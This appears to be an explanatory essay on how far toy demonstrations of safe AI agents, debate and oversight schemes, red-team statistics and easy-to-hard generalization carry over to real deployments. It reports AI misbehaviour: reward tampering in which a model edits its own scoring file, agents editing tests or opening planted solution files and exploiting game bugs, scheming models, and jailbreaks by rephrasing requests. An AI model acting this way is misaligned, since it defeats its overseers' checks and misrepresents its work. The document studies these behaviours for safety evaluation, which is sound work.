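# How much toy demonstrations of safe autonomous agents tell us about harder deployments

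## What a small demonstration of a safe agent is, and what it can be used to claim

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It reads files, runs programs and sends messages, choosing each step in light of the last. Some of those steps can do damage, so developers use an oversight scheme, a procedure by which people or trusted models check and correct the agent's work. The person or model checking the work is the overseer, and the AI system being checked is the producer. In a software firm, the producer might be a coding agent and the overseer an engineer who reads each change before it goes live.

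Researchers usually try an oversight scheme on something small first. A toy demonstration is a small experiment, on easy tasks with checkable answers, meant to show that a safety method works. The target deployment is the harder real use to which researchers or their readers want to apply the result. There is always some distribution shift between the two, which is a difference between the cases a system met in training or testing and those it meets later. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. The term comes from psychology and the social sciences, which contrast it with internal validity, the correctness of a conclusion within the experiment itself.

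Researchers use toy tasks because they are cheap to run, their failures hurt nobody, and they have known answers, so an experimenter can count how often the overseer went wrong. Most target deployments have no known answers to check against, which is one reason the toy results are hard to apply to them.

### A debate over handwritten digits

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes an oversight scheme for AI systems more capable than the people who check them. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each agent only for winning. The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both agents, and the judge can reach correct answers to questions they could not have settled alone.

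Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate of this kind, so the experiment replaced language with images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to name the digit from a handful of the image's nonzero pixels (those with some ink), picked at random. The two debaters saw the whole image. One was assigned the honest role and claimed the true digit, and the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

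| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie left open | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column gives the main result. The scoring of the debates more than offset the judge's advantage of choosing between two digits, rather than among ten as in the random-pixel test. Each image was played nine times, once for each possible lie, and went to the liar if any of the lies succeeded. A judge that guessed at random in every game would get all nine right for about one image in 512.

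Much of the gain depended on requiring the liar to name its false digit beforehand. Without that requirement, the liar won on any wrong guess by the judge, and the honest player's share dropped to the figures in the third column. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

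The experiment also replaced most parts of the real proposal. The proposal calls for debaters that think better than the judge, but few such systems existed, so the experiment used debaters that know more than the judge because they can see the picture. A network stood in for the human judge. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose the pixels, trying 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge's scores. Irving and colleagues wrote that "we have demonstrated only a basic experiment for MNIST images", and OpenAI, where they worked, announced the experiments in May 2018 as a preliminary proof of concept. Later that year, Jan Leike and colleagues called the results promising in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and named two open questions: whether lying stays harder than telling the truth once statements are no longer easy to fact-check, and whether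 people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deceit.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later reworking of the game, points out that the 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It adds a comparison with "consultancy", in which a single adviser picks what the judge sees. Pixels chosen by anyone who can see the picture might beat random ones, in which case some of the gain would not come from the contest between two debaters.

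Later experiments moved debate to written text, but the digit game has stayed in use. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses it as the proof of concept for a different scheme. Debate works only if one of the two debaters argues for the truth, an assumption the new scheme is meant to avoid. It relies on the ability of whoever runs an AI model to save its state and restore it later. The overseer asks a question, rewinds the model to the saved state and asks another. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the model cannot adjust its story as the questioning goes on.

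For the experiment, they trained a judge of the 2018 design, which matched the original's accuracy of 59.4% on random six-pixel views. They replaced the debaters with a computation that shows the judge many random views of one image and takes a majority vote on whether the image shows, say, a 7. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million. At every size, the overseer could check the outcome by consulting the judge only about 76 times, with a mathematical guarantee that it would accept a false outcome less than once in a trillion times. At the largest size, the check took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation.

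So the 2018 experiment measured whether the honest side wins, while the 2026 experiment measured how much work checking takes. The later experiment included no cheating model; the protection against cheating comes from the proof. Guan and colleagues do not present their experiment as a realistic benchmark, and they list several ways in which the task was easy. They selected 50 images on which the vote was clear. The views were chosen at random, whereas a debater would have picked them to mislead. For a plain majority vote, the overseer could also have estimated the answer by sampling about 76 views itself, without questioning an AI model.

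### Two hundred coding tickets

The debaters in the digit game only reveal pixels. A hypothetical case is closer to commercial practice. Suppose a company builds a coding agent and tests it on 200 short tickets, which are small requests such as fixing a bug or renaming a field. An engineer reviews every change before it takes effect. The agent finishes all 200, and the reviewer finds no unsafe acts, such as deleting data, disabling a log, or using a password that the ticket did not call for. Based on this record, the company wants to let the agent run servers for weeks at a time.

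Here the tickets are the toy demonstration and the servers are the target deployment. The distribution shift between them includes differences in duration, oversight and reversibility. Work on the servers runs much longer than a ticket, so an early mistake can cause others for days. An engineer can read every line of a small fix but not every command of a three-week run. The engineer can also send a faulty fix back for correction, but may be unable to recover a wiped database.

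The 200 tickets let the maker estimate *p*, the chance that the agent commits an unsafe act on a ticket. But the maker needs to know *q*, the chance that the agent commits one during a stretch of server work. Inferring *q* from *p* requires a further premise, such as that *q* is at most some known multiple of *p*. The tickets cannot establish that premise, and another 2,000 would only make the estimate of *p* more precise.

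### Showing that something can happen

Some demonstrations are meant only to show that something can happen, and one clear case is enough for that, however unusual the circumstances. The circumstances start to matter when someone uses the case to estimate how a system will behave elsewhere.

Psychologists argued over this point long before AI researchers did. Critics complained that experiments in artificial settings, such as those in which students send blasts of noise to an unseen stranger, reveal little about violence in the street. In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), the psychologist Douglas Mook replied that many such experiments were never meant to predict real-world behavior. He described four situations in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable, and the digit game partly fits each one.

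An experiment can show that something is possible, whether or not it usually happens. In the digit game, a judge that errs two times in five on random evidence was right almost nine times in ten when two better-informed players competed to convince it. An experiment may also test what a theory predicts for the laboratory itself. The theory of debate predicts that honest players win when both sides play well, so if liars had won most of the digit games, that would have counted against the theory before anyone tried it on a harder question. Artificial conditions can make a result more convincing when they should have prevented it, as with the rule that gave the liar nine attempts at every image. Finally, an experiment may create conditions that exist nowhere else. For example, the search program had full access to the judge's scores, which imitates a debater whose training has left no errors.

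Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, took Mook's side. Mook's defence is good for the experiments it covers, but it offers little to the maker of the coding agent, whose question is about servers. Only its point about added force could help. A clean record, established by a full audit afterwards, would count for more if the trial had been harsher than the real job, with passwords left lying about and a reviewer who saw only one change in ten. The actual trial was milder, with two hundred easy tickets under full review.

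Demonstrations of possibility are also more informative about unsafe behavior than about safe behavior. One case of an agent wiping a database refutes the claim that it never would, while one case of an agent behaving well refutes only the claim that it never does, which hardly anyone holds. Demonstrations of oversight schemes can show somewhat more, since people may seriously doubt that a weak judge can gain anything from stronger debaters, and the digit game is a counterexample.

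Most of the argument about possibility results in AI safety has concerned bad behaviour. On the field's discussion forums, a "demo paper" is an experiment that proves only that some bad behaviour can occur. One example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a June 2024 paper on reward tampering, which is when an AI system alters the code that computes its own score. The paper trained a language model on a series of progressively worse habits, then gave it tasks in which it could edit the scoring file. The model rarely edited the file, and when it did, it often told the user. The tampering did not appear without the earlier training.

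Critics complain that such papers depend too much on each reader's judgement of whether an elaborate set-up is realistic enough, so readers who already expect disaster are persuaded and sceptics are not. Defenders usually treat a demo paper as an existence proof, accepting the contrived set-up and drawing no conclusion about how common the behaviour is. That seems the right way to read these papers. The digit game has the advantage that its set-up is simple and nobody disputes whether an image shows a 5.

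Researchers also disagree about whether to use toy experiments at all. Some prefer to look for problems in full-size models where they can, because they think the work should stay close to real systems and that a lasting solution may depend on how large models in particular behave. Others answer that a large system has so many interacting parts that a good result is weak evidence for the idea behind it, so they would start with a small model that isolates the effect and then move to realistic data. The second group is right that a small experiment can show why a method works, but the first group has the better case when the aim is to predict what will happen in deployment.

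### Claims about a procedure and claims about a model

A developer who reports a safe agent may be claiming that a training procedure produces safe models wherever someone runs it, or that one trained model, which the developer has tested and now wants to deploy unchanged, is safe. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

A developer can test a model by keeping it fixed and varying its tasks, but testing the procedure that trained it requires running the whole training from scratch many times, in varied settings, and counting how many of the resulting models are safe. The 200 tickets are therefore 200 observations of one model but only one observation of the procedure. If the developer retrains the agent on server work before releasing it, the released model will not have completed any of the tickets. The developer will then have to rely on the claim about the procedure,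 for which it has only that one observation.

A claim about a training procedure might fail because the procedure yields safe models in every sandbox (a closed test environment) but unsafe ones when training takes place in the real world, which differs from all the sandboxes. A claim about a single model might fail because the model learned to serve the simulated people in its sandbox, and tests there don't show how that habit would carry over to real people. The evidence is stronger when researchers begin with a theory of why the procedure should work, because the sandbox then tests a prediction. If they merely adjusted the procedure until the sandbox results looked good, those results are their only evidence that it works.

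The digit game supports neither kind of claim about debaters, since nobody trained any. Its result is about the oversight scheme, in which the honest side usually wins with this judge and near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues treated it as a separate question whether practical training can find such play.

The 200 tickets are weak evidence that the review works, though the maker may want to cite them for that as well as for the agent's safety. If the agent committed no unsafe act, the reviewer had none to catch, so the trial doesn't show whether the review would have caught one. Otherwise, the agent did commit an unsafe act and the reviewer missed it.

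## How much a passed test should raise confidence

Before the trial, the maker of the coding agent had some degree of belief that its oversight scheme would hold up on the servers. Two hundred clean tickets should change that belief, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

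odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose the maker starts with a 30% belief that the scheme is good, meaning that it would hold up on the servers. That is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. In practice the 30% might come from how often earlier small results carried over. The tickets are easy, so a good scheme has a 0.95 chance of getting through all 200 without an unsafe act, and a bad scheme has a 0.80 chance. An agent that commits an unsafe act once in 900 tickets, for example, has about an 80% chance of finishing 200 without one, but it could still wreck a database during three weeks on the servers. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, so a pass raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.51 and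 the maker's belief from 30% to about 34%.

Passing a harsher trial, with stray passwords within the agent's reach and only light review of its work, could raise confidence much more. If a good scheme would pass this trial with probability 0.70 and a bad one with probability 0.10, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the maker's belief that the scheme is good from 30% to 75%.

| Trial | Chance of a pass if good | Chance of a pass if bad | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
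|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% | 10% |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 75% | 12.5% |

A good scheme is less likely to pass the hard trial than the easy one, but passing the hard trial is stronger evidence because a bad scheme would rarely do it. If four out of five bad schemes pass a trial, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1/0.80, or 1.25, even if every good scheme passes. Improving the agent's score on the tickets therefore adds almost no evidence that the scheme is good, and the maker needs a trial that bad schemes fail.

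All these probabilities are assumptions, and disagreements about a demonstration are often about how likely a bad scheme would be to pass. Someone who puts that chance at 0.60 rather than 0.80 should raise their confidence from 30% to 40% on the same clean record.

### Why failing an easy test counts for more

A good scheme fails the easy trial with probability 0.05 and a bad one with probability 0.20. So a failure divides the odds that the scheme is good by four, which lowers confidence in it from 30% to about 10%. It would take about eight independent passes to bring confidence back to 30%.

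The imbalance arises because the maker already expected a pass. Before anyone ran a ticket, the chance of a pass, averaged over good and bad schemes, was 84.5%. A pass would raise the maker's confidence by about 4 percentage points, while a failure, which had a 15.5% chance, would lower it by about 20. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the drop must cancel exactly, because a maker who expected the trial to raise its confidence on average should have raised it already.

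In hard trials, by contrast, a pass changes the odds that a scheme is good more than a failure does. Passing the hard trial multiplies those odds by seven, while failing it only divides them by three, because good schemes often fail it too.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds a related reversal in red-teaming, where people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful output. It compares the hypothesis that a model has a given rate of harmful answers with the hypothesis that it has half that rate, and measures evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With 520 prompts, a clean record and a record with one harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates is about one in 750. The record with one harmful answer is stronger evidence when harm is rarer, by a factor of 26 at one in 10,000, and the clean record is stronger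 when harm is more common, by a factor of 1.4 at one in 100.

In the last comparison, the worse model gives a harmful answer one time in 100. It should therefore give about five in 520 answers, and the better model between two and three, so a single harmful answer, like a clean record, is evidence for the better model. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer favors the better model only when the worse model's rate is above about one in 375. Between one in 750 and one in 375, a single harmful answer counts against the model, but a clean record is stronger evidence. The serious failures that worry the maker of the coding agent are probably much rarer than one in 750, and at such rates one failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record.

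### Why repetition adds little

The maker could build a strong case from a weak test by having the agent pass it many times, but only if the passes are conditionally independent. This means that someone who already knew whether the scheme was good would learn nothing about the next pass from the previous one. Ten such passes of the easy trial would multiply the odds by 1.19 each, or about 5.6 in total, and raise belief from 30% to 70%. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) gives the same condition in logarithms, where pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying.

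Ten batches of easy tickets are not ten independent tests. If the agent's flaw appears only after days of unattended work, neither the first batch nor the tenth will expose it. Suppose that 60% of bad schemes have flaws that no ticket can trigger, and that the other 40% fail half of their batches. A bad scheme still passes a single batch with probability 0.80. Suppose also that 90% of good schemes pass every batch and 10% fail half of them, which gives the same 0.95 as before. After ten batches, nearly all the schemes that sometimes fail have failed at least once, so the likelihood ratio for ten passes is about 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. The probability that the scheme is good is then 39%, instead of the 70% that independent tests would give, and another thousand passes would barely raise it.

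Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for several safeguards failing for the same reason. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) applies their model to AI systems that review one another's work. Each extra reviewer reduces the chance that all of them miss a fault for separate reasons, but not the chance that they all miss it for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the techniques always fail together.

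Software engineers once hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Passes on easy tickets are correlated for the same reason.

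Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, extend the argument to whole safety assessments. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable agent is safe. Suppose the agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). If we count the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, and nobody has noticed, the true probability of scheming is much higher. The overall assessment can then be badly overconfident even if every paper is right about its own uncertainty. Errors in single papers that survive review are a separate danger.

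Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlations to research agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and studies that share methods and assumptions. Comparing papers in pairs will not catch every dependence, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The correlations can also change suddenly. If the new model gains an ability that a whole group of papers had ruled out, those papers all fail at once. Assessors could simplify the calculation by relying on a few key papers, but then they must trust whoever picked them. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strong these correlations are in practice. Still, when most of the evidence is favorable, assuming independence leads to too much confidence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls this failure "quiet", because the calculation returns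 a reassuring number whether or not the assumption holds.

### What zero failures in n trials allows

A clean record also puts an upper limit on *p*, the chance that the agent commits an unsafe act on a ticket. The chance of *n* clean tickets in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*.

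The limit for 200 tickets is 1.5%. At that rate, a million tickets would lead to 15,000 unsafe acts. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot rule out 1.5%.

The same caution applied to surgery in the 1990s, when some surgeons reported no deaths from new keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

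The rule assumes that trials are independent, but tickets rarely are. Suppose the 200 tickets came from eight codebases, 25 from each, and results within a codebase have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics, which Kaur recommends for red-team prompts, divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the correlation within each group. Here the divisor is 3.4, so the 200 tickets count as about 59 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 5%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises using a fuller statistical model for a formal bound.

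The rule also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, so it limits *p* but not *q*, the chance of an unsafe act during server work. Kaur gives a short proof that a clean test record, however long, cannot by itself put an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. If a system always fails in one kind of situation and never elsewhere, and that situation is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of the deployment, the system will nearly always pass the test and still fail in almost every deployed case.

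Some statisticians object to the rule itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the zero with everything else they know and report the whole range of plausible rates, since a deliberately cautious limit can mislead when used in a later calculation. The paper considers it "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for a maker with solid knowledge to draw on, for instance from hundreds of similar agents on similar tickets. A maker with little such knowledge is better off with the rule of three, so long as nobody mistakes 1.5% for a best estimate.

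A limit on the risk from a single attempt also has to be converted into a limit on the risk from many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous abilities, where the reassuring result is that the agent fails. In a record published in 2024, two Google models each failed ten times at each of a task's four steps. If any failure in real use sent the agent back to the first step, each model's 40 failures would support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent could keep its progress after a failure, the same record would cover only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the untested assumption that the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than in the test.

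### Demonstrating very high reliability

Many uses require failure rates far below 1.5%. Aviation engineers faced this problem early, because a common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Two papers from 1993 worked out how much testing it would take to show that software meets such a standard.

Littlewood and Strigini found that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion of it should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again before it fails. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By similar reasoning, a maker who began with no opinion about *p* should give even odds that the next 200 tickets will be clean, and about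 one chance in 5,000 that the next million will be.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach high confidence after a short test, but the confidence comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a program to run for a million hours and can test it for only a thousand. That person must almost believe before the test that the program will run for a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify so strong a belief and found little. One possible source is the record of the development method, but after *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a training procedure has produced a safe agent in its only attempt, the chance that it will produce another is two in three.

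Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and ten thousand copies tested at the same time would run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

Engineers also can't establish such high reliability by combining several less reliable programs, since they would have to show that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli wrote of experiments on such claims that "negative results are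 possible, but never positive results".

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message two decades later. Computers had become so fast and cheap that developers could run very long tests in simulation, so the main doubt had shifted from test length to whether the simulation is faithful and the program that marks the answers is correct. They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, though others often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence about it.

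An AI agent is well suited to mass simulation. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of three-week server runs contain an unsafe act, the maker needs 300 runs without one. Done one after another, these runs would take 17 years, but 300 copies of the agent on simulated servers would finish them in three weeks. The maker would still have to find out whether the simulated servers resemble real ones and whether its checks would detect an unsafe act.

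### Three conditions for a red-team result

Kaur sets three conditions that a safety evaluation must meet before anyone can apply its results to deployment. The test must have enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use. The system must also behave well on items outside the test, so that a pass reflects a general property rather than a learned response to familiar wording.

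On the first condition, Kaur examined the statistical power of eight widely used sets of test prompts, meaning the chance that each would detect a difference that really exists. If one model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, power ranged from 15% to 59%. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would detect the difference 23% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. These figures rest on assumed harm rates, and Kaur concedes that the eight sets do not all measure the same thing; one, for instance, tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

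Checking a single model against a fixed limit takes fewer prompts. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. Ruling out a harm rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the sets contains. A model with that rate would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time. Those 520 clean answers would favor a rate of half that over one in 1,000 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, hardly better than the 200 tickets. If the higher of the two rates is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not double the odds in favor of the lower one. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

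The other two conditions are harder to quantify. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. As for the third condition, published attacks have got past models' refusals by rephrasing a request in the past tense or translating it into another language.

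Besides adding prompts, developers can strengthen a test by using attacks that succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose a skilled team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety. A fixed list of prompts that draws harmful answers from an unsafe model one time in 1,000, and from a safe one half as often, would need about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to match that. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure has a ratio of only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a test informative. Few developers report either rate. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate against unsafe models with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. The maker of the coding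 agent could do something similar by running the 200 tickets with an older agent that is known to have caused damage on servers. If that agent also passed, the 0.80 would look about right or even too low.

The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence needs to be. Suppose the maker considers a disaster on the servers a hundred times worse than a needless delay. By Kaur's decision rule, it should deploy only if the odds that the scheme is good are at least 100 to 1. Reaching those odds from 3 to 7 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 233, but the clean tickets provide only 1.19. Three passes on the hard trial would provide 343, provided that each trial could expose flaws that the others would miss.

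## Tasks harder and longer than those in the demonstration

The server work is both harder and longer than the tickets, and either difference could make *q* much higher than *p*. On harder tasks, an agent may cheat more often and may not apply what it learned from corrections on easy ones. Harder work is also more difficult to check, especially when the overseer is less capable than the agent. On longer tasks, a small risk at each step adds up.

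### Learning from easy tasks

If the maker trains its agent on the engineer's corrections to the 200 tickets, the agent then has to apply what it learned to the servers, where the engineer can check much less of the work. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model trained only on easy examples also improves on hard ones.

Two results from 2024 were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues found that models fine-tuned (given further training) on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions from the same subject as models fine-tuned on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues had mixed results with models that answer questions, but better ones with reward models, which score other models' answers. A reward model trained on easy problems could also judge harder ones. That would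 be useful for oversight, because people could judge the easy work and leave the hard work to the reward model.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the idea on a much finer scale of difficulty. They took six sets of questions in science, mathematics, reasoning and other subjects, and collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each set. They then ranked the questions with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, treating each language model as a student:

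P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

Here θ*ⱼ* is the ability of model *j* and β*ᵢ* is the difficulty of question *i*. Both come from the same table of right and wrong answers. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if its ability is 2 units above the difficulty and 12% if it is 2 units below. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by β*ᵢ* gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them wrong.

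Kordi and colleagues sorted each set by difficulty into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with their scores before fine-tuning. Training on a bin helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was wide, it sometimes made a model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions from many academic subjects, training the largest model on the easiest bin improved its scores on other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and on one set of reasoning puzzles it made the model worse at them.

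These findings conflict with the 2024 results less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared training with no training. On one set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found that training on any one difficulty bin helped little with the others. Easy and hard training could look equally good on such questions because neither helps much. Hase and colleagues also noted that the benefit of easy examples may decline when the difficulty gap is large enough, but a scale with only two or three levels can hardly show such a decline.

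A demonstration that seems easy to people may not be easy for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking of difficulty for models with the usual human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps, and found that most of these measures had little or no correlation with it. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on MMLU-Pro longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

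The engineer may therefore be wrong about which tickets are easy for the agent, since it may find some quick fixes among the hardest tasks and handle some daunting server chores easily. The maker would do better to rank tasks by how often agents fail them, though this is difficult for server work without known answers.

### Results with reinforcement learning

Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers it is given. Training on easy tasks seems to carry over to harder ones better with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

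In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on planning problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to make a salad if some steps can run in parallel. The training set contained only the 802 simpler problems, while the tests also included more complex ones. Reinforcement learning produced the best results on the complex problems, and fine-tuning on bare answers was the only method that brought no improvement. Lin and colleagues note that this agrees with Sun and colleagues' findings. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

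Agents show a similar pattern. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model in five simulated environments. They sorted the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how well the model did on them before training. The table gives the model's average score on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks only | After hard tasks only |
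|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by web search) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks gave 64% to 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agents were adapting to the environment. An agent that has learned how a shopping site works can use that knowledge on every purchase, easy or hard. The smallest gain was in SearchQA, where hard questions probably depend more on factual knowledge and less on using the controls.

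If that explanation is right, the skill should be much less useful in other environments, and it was. Training in one environment raised the model's score there by 15 to 65 points but changed its average score in the other four by between −3 and +7. Training in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 29 to 10. An agent trained on tickets and then asked to manage a fleet of servers would face a new environment as well as a harder task.

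Other experiments with reinforcement learning found less transfer even without a change of environment. In *POPE* (2026), researchers trained a model on 256 hard reasoning problems, with or without 256 easy ones mixed in. The easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then leveled off and solved fewer of them than when trained on the hard problems alone. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents trained on two puzzle games, Sokoban and Minesweeper, did worse as the researchers added boxes or mines. A training method that encouraged exploration raised scores on the hardest levels by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper, but did not stop the decline.

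All these experiments measure correct answers or completed tasks. On harder tasks, an agent could keep its skill at fixing software but lose the habit of leaving logs alone, so its developer also needs evidence about its behavior.

### Cheating on harder puzzles

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success while failing the purpose of the task. A coding agent does this if it edits a test so that broken code passes, and a research agent can game the metrics in its own experiments. If agents cheat mostly when honest work fails, easy tasks will reveal little reward hacking.

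Researchers usually have to count cheating by reading through what an agent did, or by asking another model to. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting opportunities to cheat. Models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle (sliding numbered tiles into order) with access to a set of files. One file held the solution, and another exposed a bug in the game's code, such as a faulty check that allowed illegal moves. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug.

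Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. Harder levels of Wordle allowed fewer guesses, harder levels of Tower of Hanoi had more disks, and harder levels of the 15-puzzle began with more shuffling. Five models played each puzzle ten times at each level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and puzzles, the share of games that included a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

Ten games are too few to say much about one model at one level. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that never hacked in ten games could still have a hack rate of 26%. The result is more convincing because the pattern recurs across models and puzzles. Some of the hacks may have been accidents, since a weak player can make illegal moves by mistake and a game with more disks gives it more chances. That would not explain a rise in hacking in Wordle, where harder levels allow fewer guesses. Roth and colleagues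 also found cases in which a model acknowledged the rules in its written reasoning before breaking them.

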